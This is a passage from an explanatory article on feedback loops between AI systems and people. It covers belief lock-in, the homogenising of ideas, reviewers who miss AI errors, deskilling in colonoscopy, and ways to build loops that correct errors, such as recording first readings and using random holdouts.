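| 0.11 | 1.21 | about 832,000 |

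By then the people and the AI have observed a total of 10,100 journeys, so with a trust of 0.11 everyone is about 80 times as confident as the combined evidence justifies.

However, the belief they lock in may be very close to the truth. If a single day's delay typically differs from the average by 5 minutes, the group with a trust of 0.11 ends up wrong by only about 8 seconds, while someone who kept records alone would still be wrong by about 30 seconds after 100 days. The theorem shows that the group never reaches the exact truth, but not how far off it will be. Greater trust would lock the group in earlier, on less evidence, and so with a larger error. The bigger danger is that people can no longer learn. If the bus company changed the timetable on day 101, their estimates would hardly move.

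### How much depends on the assumptions?

The model assumes that nobody accounts for the loop. Qiu and colleagues defend this assumption by pointing out that developers train AI systems on people's preferences as if the systems had not influenced those preferences, and that users tend to see a chatbot as an objective third party. But people can escape the loop without understanding it. In the bus example, lowering trust from 0.11 to 0.09 for any reason is enough.

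The number of users also matters less than it appears to in the formula. With a million users and a trust of 0.1, the quantity would be about 10,000, but an AI is unlikely to give each person as much weight when it has a million users as when it has a hundred. Qiu and colleagues accept that trust in each person tends to fall as a group grows. If the AI simply averaged its users' beliefs, λ₁ would be 1/(*N* − 1) and the quantity would equal λ₂. Lock-in would then require people to trust the AI more than they trust themselves.

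The model also assumes that the AI has almost no evidence of its own. Qiu and colleagues describe the AI as learning its beliefs from people, although in their equations it observes as much as one person does. Real AI systems also learn from sources such as program tests and scientific data. In the model, such evidence would make the locked-in belief more accurate without moving the threshold, because evidence accumulates steadily while recycled confidence grows exponentially. Qiu and colleagues leave open how fact-checking and independent AI abilities would interact with the loop.

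A shared AI can also distort beliefs when confidence plays no part. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models people who each receive one piece of evidence at the start, then repeatedly average their opinion with the opinions of people they know and the AI's answer. They reach a consensus with or without the AI, and the paper examines whose evidence counts towards that consensus.

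Suppose two thirds of people belong to a majority group, and two people are five times as likely to be connected if they belong to the same group. The majority's evidence deserves 67% of the weight in the consensus, but without an AI it gets 76%. Suppose people also consult an AI that learns from everyone equally and replaces its answer completely each round. If everyone gives the AI a weight of 20%, the majority's share falls to 72%. If the minority gives it 90% and the majority 1%, the share rises to 81%, which is worse than having no AI. But if the AI keeps 99% of its previous answer each round, the share is 67% or 68% in both cases, because the AI preserves what people thought before they influenced each other.

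Acemoglu and colleagues prove a general version of this result for societies with two fairly segregated groups. If the AI updates slowly enough, some ways of weighting its training data improve learning across all the patterns of segregation and use they consider, but practically none do if it updates too quickly. The advantage of slow updating depends on all the evidence arriving at the start. When the world changes, an AI that updates slowly also preserves outdated beliefs, as iNaturalist's range map did with the grey squirrel.

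### A simulated population and real chats

Qiu and colleagues also simulated lock-in with language models instead of equations. They had GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, play 100 people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum. The four topics included whether population decline is good for future generations and whether the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg harmed her legacy by not retiring. In each round, the simulated people consulted an "authority", played by the same model, which based its views on theirs. On all four topics, opinions converged near one end of the scale. In the Ginsburg debate, opinions started divided around the midpoint of 0.5 and ended close to 0.9 after 200 rounds.

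The instructions probably contributed to this. They described the authority as an expert, told the simulated people to take an unambiguous stance, and told the authority to choose among existing beliefs. No new evidence entered the simulation. A population that keeps copying its own opinions tends to lose some of them by chance. One model also played every part, so all the participants shared its leanings. The simulation shows that a loop like this can produce agreement, but not whether real people would agree or how quickly.

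Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a set of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through a separate website over about a year. They used a language model to extract millions of concepts from the conversations, then arranged these in a hierarchy from broad themes down to specific ideas. To measure diversity, they picked pairs of concepts from users' messages and found the narrowest theme that contained both. If most pairs share only a very broad theme, people are writing about very different things. The main analysis covered concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

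On this measure, diversity fell over the year among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to GPT-3.5. The researchers then looked for a sudden change in the trend whenever the website updated a model, on the theory that the new version had learned from more recent human data. The trend turned downwards at all three updates they could study. They repeated the analysis with five other combinations of measures and data. For the last GPT-3.5 update, only two of the six results were significant, and one of the others pointed towards more diversity.

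A separate analysis followed the most active 1% of users and accounted for differences between them. Model updates were associated with lower diversity in all six regressions, but the association was statistically significant in only two. It was not significant in the regression that used the main measure (*p* = 0.07).

Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. Something else may have changed around the same time, or users may have moved certain tasks from one model to another. The analysis also can't show that the new versions had learned anything from users' changed beliefs, so it doesn't observe the feedback loop itself. It doesn't measure beliefs directly either, and someone who asks about fewer political subjects hasn't necessarily changed their mind about any of them. A trial that randomly gave some users an altered chatbot would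 be more informative, and the researchers suggest that outsiders could run one with a browser extension.

### Better stories that are more alike

Experiments on writing provide stronger evidence because researchers can decide who gets an AI's help. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story. Some worked alone, some could request one opening idea from GPT-4, and some could request up to five. Another 600 people, who didn't know about the AI, rated the stories.

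Access to five AI-generated story ideas raised ratings of a story's novelty by 8.1% and of its usefulness, which included its potential to become a publishable book, by 9.0%. Writers who scored lowest on a word test of creativity gained the most. But the ideas also made the stories more alike. Access to one idea increased a story's similarity to the rest of its group by 10.7% of the full range found among unaided stories. Access to five increased it by 8.9%, so letting writers request more ideas did little to restore variety.

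Other experiments have had mostly similar results. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025) pooled six results from 1,017 participants and found that people who worked with AI produced much less diverse ideas (*g* = −0.86), though six results are not many. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes an experiment in which ChatGPT users each came up with more ideas than other participants, but the group's ideas were more alike because ChatGPT suggested similar ones to different users.

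An AI can also change the position people argue for. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness. Heavy chatbot use was associated with a nearly 70% increase in essays that took neither side. The researchers randomly assigned who could use the chatbot, but not how heavily they used it, so people with weaker opinions may have relied on it more.

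Their analysis of editing avoids this problem. They gave three AI models 86 student essays on self-driving cars, written in 2021, along with an expert's comments, and compared the models' revisions with the students' own. The students made fairly small changes that took their essays in various directions. The models made larger changes that shifted the essays' meaning in a common direction, even when instructed to make only minimal edits.

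A 2024 study by Yakura and colleagues, cited by Abdulhai and colleagues, found that people were also beginning to use language-model-like patterns when they talk. This would mean that the influence lasts beyond the moment of writing, but people can pick up a chatbot's vocabulary without adopting its opinions. Similarly, *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) reports that when Sourati and colleagues analyzed 880,000 texts, they found that the use of language models made style more uniform but left the core content the same.

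#### Evidence against convergence

In one large experiment, groups produced more varied ideas when many of the examples they read came from ChatGPT. Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2024), in *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, asked more than 800 people for creative uses of everyday objects such as a tyre. Participants first read examples, some from earlier participants and some from ChatGPT, and their answers then became examples for the next people in the same condition. Variety also increased faster in the groups that saw many ChatGPT examples, but individual ideas were no more creative.

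This result may differ from the one for stories because the comparison groups were different. Doshi and Hauser compared AI users with people who had seen no suggestions. In the experiment by Ashkinaze and colleagues, people without AI examples read one another's ideas, which could already have made them think alike. ChatGPT's examples may have added ideas from outside the group. An AI may therefore reduce variety among people who would otherwise think independently but increase it among people who already copy each other.

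Outside experiments, some apparent convergence comes from a faulty measure. Researchers often convert texts into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and calculate how similar the lists are. Liu and Shu (2026) show in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* that the result can depend heavily on text length. An earlier study by Liu suggested that conservatives' comments on Reddit became more alike after ChatGPT's release. When Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of the same length, 81% of the difference between conservatives and liberals remained. Once they corrected for length, they found no convergence after ChatGPT's release within either political camp or on the technical Stack Exchange sites they studied. The two camps did grow more similar to each other, but this happened between 2019 and 2022, before ChatGPT existed.

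Liu and Shu checked the story experiment and found that the AI-assisted stories were more alike under all three embedding methods they tried. Their criticism doesn't directly apply to the WildChat analysis either, which compared concepts in a tree instead of whole messages.

Using different chatbots may not stop people from converging, because different models often give similar answers. Jiang and colleagues (2025) called this the "Artificial Hivemind" and reported that 25 models' metaphors about time fell into two groups. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the test with 15 newer models and found many minor variations, although 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river. They also found that time was one of the least varied of 12 topics, and that asking for variety in the prompt made the answers more varied.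 The original study did not collect answers from people, so we don't know how many of them would also have compared time to a river.

### More variety for each person, less for the city

An AI can make each person's choices more varied while making everyone's choices more alike. Suppose ten people each eat only at their own local café, and an app persuades them all to rotate among the same three popular cafés. Each person now visits three cafés instead of one, but the group visits three instead of ten.

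In *The urban impact of AI*, Mauro, Minici and Pappalardo (2026) found this pattern in a simulation based on the movements of 1,083 people in New York. Whenever someone wanted to visit a certain kind of place, they either followed a recommendation or chose for themselves. The recommender retrained every week on the resulting visits. The researchers used the Gini coefficient to measure how unevenly visits were spread across venues. It is 0 when every venue gets the same number of visits and rises towards 1 as visits concentrate on a few.

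When everyone always followed the advice of a recommender based on a neural network, the average coefficient for one person's visits fell from about 0.2 to 0.09, so individuals spread their visits more evenly. But the coefficient for the whole city rose by about 47%, to 0.7, because the new places people tried were mostly the same ones. The most popular tenth of venues received 33% of attention in the original data and 57% of people's first visits to new venues in the simulation.

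This depended on the recommender. One that suggested places similar to those a person had already visited made the city's visits about 7% more even than with no recommender. Results for Tokyo were similar to those for New York. Mauro and colleagues describe the work as a what-if analysis, because only the platforms have the data to observe the actual loop.

### Echo chambers and model collapse

Social media recommenders raise almost the opposite worry: by personalising what people see, they might confine users with different views to separate echo chambers, where they hear mainly opinions like their own. A population could then become more divided even as the people within each chamber grew more alike. Qiu and colleagues cite randomised trials, observational studies and simulations that found such effects, as well as studies that did not, and note that systematic reviews have reached no definite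 conclusion.

A chatbot that gives everyone similar answers is more likely to bring people's views closer together, while one that adapts to each user could move them further apart. Qiu and colleagues argue that personalisation would only replace one large echo chamber with many small ones. But by their formula, a chatbot that learns from a single user causes lock-in only if λ₁λ₂ is above 1, so at least one side must trust the other more than itself. This condition is much stricter than the one for a group of 100 people, where trust of just over 0.1 is enough.

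Model collapse is a different problem, in which models get worse as they train on text or images that other models produced. It can happen without anyone changing their mind, as in Taori and Hashimoto's loop. But lock-in requires people to absorb what the AI tells them, so training only on text written by people could prevent collapse without preventing lock-in.

### When is agreement a loss?

On a question with a right answer, agreement can mean that people have learned from each other. In the bus example, people with a trust of 0.09 come to agree and are more accurate than any of them would be alone. The group with a trust of 0.11 also agrees, so how much people agree doesn't show whether they have learned or locked in. It would be more useful to ask whether their confidence matches the independent evidence, and whether they would notice if the timetable changed.

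A shared AI can also lose knowledge that only some people have. Acemoglu and colleagues compare one AI that covers every topic with separate AIs that each learn from the group with first-hand knowledge of a topic, such as a local industry. In their model, the specialised AIs improve learning on every topic, and replacing them with the general AI worsens learning on at least one topic. This assumes that each group relies more on the AI for its own topic than the other group does.

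For stories and restaurants, where there is no single right answer, variety is valuable in itself. Doshi and Hauser compare their experiment's result to a social dilemma, because each writer does better by using the AI but readers as a whole get a narrower range of stories. A writer who judges the AI only by its effect on their own story has no reason to stop using it.

Political and moral opinions are harder to judge. If people express less diverse opinions, they may have dropped a prejudice or stopped thinking of alternatives, and the WildChat measure can't distinguish the two. The neutral essays about money and happiness are also ambiguous, since the chatbot might have shown people the merits of the other side. But heavy users in that experiment were significantly more likely to say that the essay was not in their own voice, which suggests that at least some of them had not been persuaded.

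## Can people still correct an AI they have come to rely on?

People who think alike because they use the same AI may also overlook the same mistakes when they check its work. The usual safeguard against machine bias is human review, in which a person approves or changes the label, diagnosis or decision that the AI proposes. This works only if reviewers notice the AI's errors. They may miss an error because they are bored and approve the answer without looking, or because they have learned the AI's bias and see nothing wrong even when they look carefully.

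### Who notices a wrong figure?

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' greenhouse gas reports. Each screen showed a table and a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and participants marked the figure as correct or incorrect. ("Scope" refers to the source of the emissions, such as a company's own operations or its purchased electricity.) The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, so they controlled the errors, and they knew the right answers from expert labels. Each person checked ten tables, but only the last seven counted towards the results, and four of those had wrong figures.

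The experiment varied three things:

- The AI's first three figures were either all right or all wrong.
- Some participants who rejected a figure had to type in the correct one, while others only had to reject it.
- Half of the participants could earn a bonus of £0.75, on top of £1.95, if they were among the most accurate 10%.

Neither the early errors nor the bonus made a meaningful difference, but the typing requirement did. People who had to type a correction rejected fewer figures, so they accepted more wrong ones and threw out fewer right ones. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for other factors. The extra work seems to have made people more reluctant to object without making them worse at telling right figures from wrong ones. This reluctance can still do harm in a feedback loop, because the errors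 people accept are all the AI's own. Beck and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Fort and Sagot in which people who labelled text from scratch made fairly random errors, while those who checked a machine's suggestions made more systematic ones.

Detection depended far more on the kind of error. Participants caught 82% of figures with typos, such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or scope. They caught only 31% of errors that required understanding the labelling rules. On another table that required specialist knowledge, 79% of participants rejected a correct figure. The 31% probably comes from a single table, and the experiment had no group that worked without AI suggestions, so it can't show how many people deferred to the AI and how many didn't understand the rule.

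About 1,230 of the participants had answered questions about AI and automation a week earlier, and their attitudes predicted performance better than their demographics did. Sceptics caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. They may have been more accurate only because this AI was wrong so often. Suppose a sceptic catches 70% of errors and wrongly rejects 30% of correct figures, while an enthusiast catches 60% and wrongly rejects 25%. If four in seven figures are wrong, the sceptic is right 70% of the time and the enthusiast 66%. If only 5% are wrong, the enthusiast is right 74% of the time and the sceptic 70%, though the sceptic still catches more of the errors.

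A bias is harder to notice than a wrong number, because each biased decision may look reasonable on its own. In the German hiring study *Michael is better than Mehmet*, people reviewing a systematically biased system changed its scores much as they would have if its mistakes had been random. Those with more positive attitudes towards the applicants' group were more likely to notice the bias and correct for it. It is hard to find out how well professional recruiters do because researchers can almost never get real hiring data, as Aylin Caliskan explains in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025).

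Reviewers may also approve an answer they doubt because agreeing seems less risky. Allan Tucker, a computer scientist quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, points out that an expert who overrules an AI and turns out to be wrong has to defend that decision.

### How approved mistakes confirm the model

When a developer treats reviewed answers as the truth, the mistakes reviewers accept make the AI look more accurate than it is. Suppose an AI labels 1,000 cases and gets 200 wrong. Reviewers catch 31% of the errors, as they did with the labelling rule, and never reject a correct label. They fix 62 wrong labels and approve the other 138. If the developer scores the AI's original labels against the reviewed ones, 938 match and the AI appears to be 94% accurate, though its real accuracy is 80%.

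Any model that avoids the mistakes also loses points when scored against the approved labels. A perfect model would disagree with the 138 wrong labels and score only 86%, so a developer who compared it with the flawed model would keep the flawed one.

Retraining on the approved labels can remove the errors that reviewers catch easily and preserve the ones they often miss. Suppose an AI always reads one kind of table from the wrong column, and reviewers correct 77% of these mistakes. Most of the labels for such tables are now right, so a model that gives the most likely answer will learn to use the correct column. But if the AI always misapplies a rule and reviewers correct only 31% of the results, 69% of the labels are still wrong, and the retrained model will misapply the rule every time. In this simple case, reviewers need to correct more than half of the errors to change what the model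 does.

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 people labelled texts on subjective questions, some with a language model's suggestions and some without. Those who saw suggestions adopted many of them, so their labels came to resemble the model's. They also felt more confident but worked no faster. Using their labels as the reference answers inflated models' scores. For some labels, the F1 score was as much as 0.56 higher than when the reference answers came from people who had seen no suggestions. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a model's positive labels that are right with the share of actual positives it finds.

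Subjective questions have no answer key, so the experiment can't show whether the suggestions made the labels worse. But the models had not improved, so their scores rose because people gave different reference answers. Adding reviewers wouldn't necessarily reveal this. Beck and colleagues note that when reviewers have all seen the same suggestions, their agreement can make their labels look better than they are.

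### Do experts lose the skill?

Reviewers may lose their ability to catch an AI's errors through lack of practice. In the two-line model, this would lower the independent correction *c* over time. A drop from 0.06 to 0.04 could raise the multiplier from 0.99 to 1.01, and errors that had been shrinking would start to grow.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems watch the video and mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021 as part of a trial. From then on, examinations were randomly assigned by date to be done with or without the AI. The study compared examinations from the three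 months before the AI was introduced with those done on AI-free days in the three months after.

The share of unaided examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the drop was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years' experience. Budzyń and colleagues think the doctors had become less motivated and less focused when working without the AI, and cite an eye-tracking experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less while using AI.

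The trial randomised AI days and AI-free days, but it couldn't randomise the periods before and after the AI's introduction, so something other than the AI may have caused the drop. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity for patients on their waiting lists. Total examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Venet Osmani, an AI researcher quoted by the Science Media Centre, suggests doctors may have been more rushed or tired, and doubts that someone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months.

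The patients had changed too. Adjusting for their age and sex did not remove the drop, but the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of them. The five female doctors' rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 male doctors' rate fell only from 25.2% to 22.4%, which was not a significant change. The drop was largest at the two centres that had found the most adenomas beforehand, as would happen if their earlier results had been unusually good by chance. The number of advanced adenomas per examination stayed about the same. In their reply to letters about the study, Budzyń and colleagues say they designed it to generate hypotheses rather than settle the question.

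#### Later studies

A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. It counted examinations in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so the Norwegian rates in the table are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

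| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after its introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while it was on. They seemed to keep part of the gain afterwards, but this almost disappeared once the researchers accounted for which doctor had done each examination. Some of these doctors did few examinations in the last phase. That phase also came an average of 17 months after the first, so growing experience could have hidden a loss. Among the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the AI was removed were 0.93 times the odds before it (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12), so a modest loss is possible.

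Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors' decline may have been temporary. The Polish doctors used AI on some days and not on others, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. If this explanation is right, the Polish result is more relevant to human review, because people who review an AI's work are usually still using it.

But doctors in Japan also alternated between working with and without AI, and their unaided detection rate didn't decline. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed one centre for three years after it installed AI in half of its examination rooms. Doctors could have improved for other reasons in that time, though, so this study could also have missed a loss of skill.

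A letter about the Japanese study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that doctors found more than twice as many invasive cancers, and more large adenomas, in the rooms without AI. It suggests that the AI may draw doctors' attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. The patients were matched rather than randomised, so the two groups may have differed. But if the letter is right, a steady or rising detection rate could hide the fact that doctors are finding fewer of the dangerous growths.

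The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of clinical deskilling only in the Polish study. Together with the later results, this suggests that a lasting loss of skill is possible but unproven. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the Polish paper, prefer to call the change "skill reallocation". A doctor whose AI reliably spots polyps may spend less effort on scanning and more on exposing the whole lining of the bowel. They consider this safe only if hospitals preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is missing or wrong. They recommend regular practice with the AI off and measuring performance separately with and without it.

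The Polish figures also show a problem with using holdouts to evaluate an AI. The AI-free days were a holdout, a randomly chosen set of cases in which the AI's advice is withheld for comparison. The AI appeared to raise detection from 22.4% on those days to 25.3%, but detection with the AI was no better than before it was introduced. A holdout shows what the AI adds for people who already use it, but if using it has changed how they work, the holdout won't show how they would have done if they had never used it.

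### What Go players learned

Professional players of the board game Go seem to have improved since AI surpassed them. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used a superhuman program to estimate the quality of more than 5.8 million moves from professional games played between 1950 and 2021. The players' decisions improved after programs such as AlphaGo appeared, and the improvement was associated with moves that nobody had played before.

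This is a historical comparison, so other changes in the game could have contributed. The measure also favours players who imitate programs, because a program did the grading. That flaw is less serious in Go than it would be in most fields, because the programs' wins are independent evidence of their judgement. Professionals play their official games without assistance, so they must have learned something, even if part of it was memorised openings. The new moves don't contradict the evidence that AI makes people's work more alike, because many players may have adopted the same ones.

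Go players learn under unusually good conditions. Between games they study a program's moves, during play they have to choose their own, and each game ends with a clear result. The strongest programs learned mainly by playing against themselves, so their evaluation of moves didn't depend on human opinion. A polyp detector, by contrast, does part of the doctor's searching during the examination, and a doctor who misses a polyp may never find out. The Go results show that relying on a strong AI as a teacher can build skill, but not that the players could spot the program's remaining errors.

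### Seeing one's own bias in an algorithm

People may find it easier to correct their own bias if they believe it belongs to an algorithm. *People see more of their biases in algorithms* (Celiktutan, Cadario and Morewedge, 2024) reports nine experiments in which people rated Uber drivers or Airbnb listings. Participants saw relevant information, such as star ratings, and a photograph or name that revealed something irrelevant, such as the driver's age or the host's likely race. They then saw a summary of either their own ratings or the ratings of an algorithm trained on those ratings, and judged how much the irrelevant feature had influenced what they saw in the summary.

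Participants saw more bias in the algorithm's ratings than in their own, even when the researchers had shown them their own ratings and told them an algorithm had produced them. Paying people for accurate judgements of bias didn't remove the difference. Participants saw about as much bias in the algorithm's ratings as in other people's, and they thought star ratings had influenced the algorithm and themselves equally. So they weren't simply more suspicious of everything an algorithm did.

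In Boston University's *Algorithms help people see and correct their biases, study shows*, Carey Morewedge explains the result by saying that people judge their own decisions on different evidence than they use for an algorithm's or another person's. When they check their own decisions for bias, they try to remember whether they thought about race or age, and usually conclude that they didn't. They can't look inside an algorithm or another person, so they look for a pattern in the decisions. The effect was strongest among people most prone to see bias in others but not in themselves.

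In the last experiment, participants could change the ratings. They were more likely to correct ratings they thought an algorithm was responsible for, and the corrected ratings were less biased. A model that has learned a person's bias could therefore help that person correct it. An employer could train a simple model on a manager's past hiring decisions, show the manager the model's overall pattern, and ask what should change.

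This can be reconciled with the evidence that reviewers overlook an AI's bias, because participants in these experiments had help that reviewers normally lack. They saw a summary of many ratings instead of one case at a time, and the researchers told them which feature to look for. Participants had also made their original ratings without any algorithm's advice, so the experiments don't show that people can recognise a bias they learned from an AI.

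The method has other limits. People who see more bias don't necessarily see it accurately, and the experiments measured corrections to existing ratings, not whether people judged the next driver more fairly. A real algorithm may also exaggerate the bias it displays. Glickman and Sharot's network exaggerated the bias in people's judgements of faces, so anyone who corrected their own judgements by the network's full bias would have overcorrected badly.

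### When approval is only an echo

The value of an approval depends on what the reviewer would have done if the AI had been wrong. Suppose a reviewer who checks a case properly is right 80% of the time, whether or not the AI is. They approve 80% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, so an approval multiplies the odds that the AI is right by 4. If reviewers approve some answers automatically, whether right or wrong, and check only the rest, an approval raises those odds by less.

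| Answers approved without checking | Effect of an approval on the odds that the AI is right | Effect of a rejection on the odds that the AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | × 4 | × 4 |
| 50% | × 1.5 | × 4 |
| 90% | × 1.07 | × 4 |

When reviewers approve 90% of answers without checking them, ten approvals of an answer raise the odds that it is correct by a factor of only 1.9, less than a single approval from someone who checked. Rejections remain fully informative, because reviewers reject an answer only after checking it. Developers therefore have reason to give corrections more weight than approvals and not to treat silence as agreement.

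The calculation fails if reviewers have learned to make the AI's error themselves, because their checks no longer help. Vicente and Matute's participants kept making a faulty AI's errors after it was turned off. Hiding the AI's answer from reviewers would stop them from approving it automatically, but it wouldn't remove what they had already learned. To catch such errors, a developer needs judgements from people who haven't used the AI, or evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

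A person's feedback can be independent evidence about one kind of AI error while merely repeating another. Participants in Beck and colleagues' study caught most swapped digits but missed most errors in applying the rules, so their approval was good evidence that the digits were right but almost no evidence that the rules had been applied correctly. In colonoscopy, a laboratory can determine whether a growth the doctor removed was an adenoma, regardless of what the doctor and the AI believed, but it can't examine a growth they both missed.

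## How can a loop be built to correct errors?

A correcting loop compares a judgement with a target, using a measurement that the AI has not influenced, and then adjusts the AI or its users by a suitable amount and at a suitable speed. Suppose an AI advises fruit growers on the chance of frost. It learned from the growers' estimates, which tend to be too high. The target is an estimate that matches how often frost occurs, and the measurement is a thermometer reading, because advice can't change the temperature. If the growers' estimates average 23% and frost comes on 20% of nights, their bias is 3 percentage points. The developer can then retrain the model, or show the growers how their estimates compared with the actual frequency of frost.

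Many loops in policing, medicine and chatbots lack an independent measurement. Police records depend on where officers patrol, patients' outcomes depend on treatment, and a user's thumbs-up depends partly on what the chatbot has persuaded them to believe. Without an independent measurement, someone also has to choose the loop's target.

In the two-line model, designers can make the AI exaggerate less (lower α), give people more outside evidence (raise *c*) or change how far people follow the advice (*k*). Most proposed methods change α or *c*.

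### Asking people before advising them

An AI that learns from judgements people made after seeing its advice is partly learning from its own output. Say the growers' own bias stays at 3 points and the AI exaggerates whatever bias it learns by half. If it learns from their unaided estimates, its bias is 4.5 points. But if the growers average their estimates with the AI's, and each new model learns from the results, the AI's bias rises to 5.6 points, then 6.5, and eventually 9. α has then doubled from 1.5 to 3, even though the growers' own judgement hasn't changed. A developer can prevent this by recording each grower's estimate before the advice appears and training only on those estimates.

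Radiology experiments show that wrong advice can strongly distort readers' final answers. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that were sometimes deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, false alarms reduced the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated unremarkable from 63% to 23%. Very experienced readers' ratings didn't change, but each group made only 30 such readings. If a hospital saved only the final ratings and trained its next model on them, the training data would include many of the current model's mistakes.

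Some hospitals already use the right order, in which the radiologist reads the scan before seeing the AI's output. The European Society of Thoracic Imaging's guide, *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, calls an AI used this way a "second reader" and one that is visible throughout a "concurrent" reader. *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on the Radiologists' Assessment*, a review of research on lung nodules, found two studies that compared them. Radiologists' detection rate was about 2 percentage points higher when the AI came second, but they took longer, and the review describes concurrent reading as much more feasible for busy departments. To help a feedback loop, the hospital would also have to save the first reading, which a radiologist may never write down.

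A first answer keeps copied errors out of the training data, but not errors that people have already learned, as Glickman and Sharot's participants did. Even the prospect of advice may change a first answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people almost never withheld judgement when they could consult an AI. If growers who have no idea about tonight's frost enter a guess because they expect advice, the guess adds noise to the training data, and noisy answers made the face network exaggerate. It therefore seems sensible to ask for the first answer before offering the AI, and to accept "don't know".

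### Withholding advice at random

Random checks can correct records that an AI's decisions have distorted. Suppose two districts each have 100 incidents, and inspectors examine a random 90% of them in the first district and 10% in the second. They record 90 incidents in the first and 10 in the second, so the first looks nine times as bad. Dividing each count by its inspection rate recovers the true figure for both districts, since 90/0.9 = 100 and 10/0.1 = 100.

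The same correction would also work in the earlier policing example, where a patrol found a crime 10% of the time in one area and 11% in the other. Dividing each area's recorded crimes by its number of patrols gives these same rates in every round, so the second area's share of patrols would stay at 52.4% instead of climbing to 99%.

Rare inspection makes the estimate noisy. In the district with 10% inspection, the number of recorded incidents typically varies by about 3 either way, and dividing by 0.1 makes this an error of about 30. In the other district the error is about 3. If inspectors examined 1% of incidents, each one they recorded would count as 100, and 37% of the time they would record none and estimate zero. With no inspection, the calculation becomes zero divided by zero, and no formula can recover the missing incidents. The method also requires inspectors to choose at random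 within each district. If they go only to the worst streets, the inspection rate can no longer be used to work out how much they missed.

Recommender systems can apply this correction because the probability that they would show each item is known. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (Krauth, Wang and Jordan, 2022) gives the example of two film fans who both like drama, while one also likes horror and the other science fiction. A system that happens to start with drama gets good ratings, recommends more drama, and treats the two as having the same taste. Random recommendations would avoid this mistake but would make the service useless. The system can instead weight each rating by 1 divided by the probability of recommending that film to that user, so ratings of unlikely recommendations count for more.

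Many services never recommend the same item to a user twice, so once a film has appeared, its probability of being recommended drops to zero and its weight becomes infinite. Krauth and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that a user would react to a film the same way at any time, which lets them use ratings from rounds when the film was still available. In a simulation with 3,000 users and 1,000 items, their method reduced the mean squared error of predicted ratings from 2.00 to 1.82, while the best earlier correction reached 1.90. In their other simulations, a model that learned from randomly chosen items usually did even better.

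The correction made users' recommendations less alike in one simulated environment but more alike in another. In the second, recommendations also became more alike when the system learned from random items, so feedback wasn't the cause. A more serious limitation for an AI adviser is that the method assumes people's reactions are fixed, while an adviser's recommendations may change what people like. Krauth and colleagues outline an extension to changing tastes, but they tested the method only in simulations.

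In medicine, reweighting can show what would have happened to a patient without treatment only if some similar patients go untreated. In the earlier hospital example, successful warnings led the retrained model to stop warning. Of 100 flagged patients, 40 would deteriorate without extra treatment and 10 with it. If doctors withheld the warning for a random 5 of every 100, about 1.5 more patients would deteriorate, for a total of 11.5, far fewer than the 20 or 25 in the retraining cycles. Once the holdout included enough patients, it would show the risk without extra treatment. Even so, few doctors would agree to withhold a treatment they believe in.

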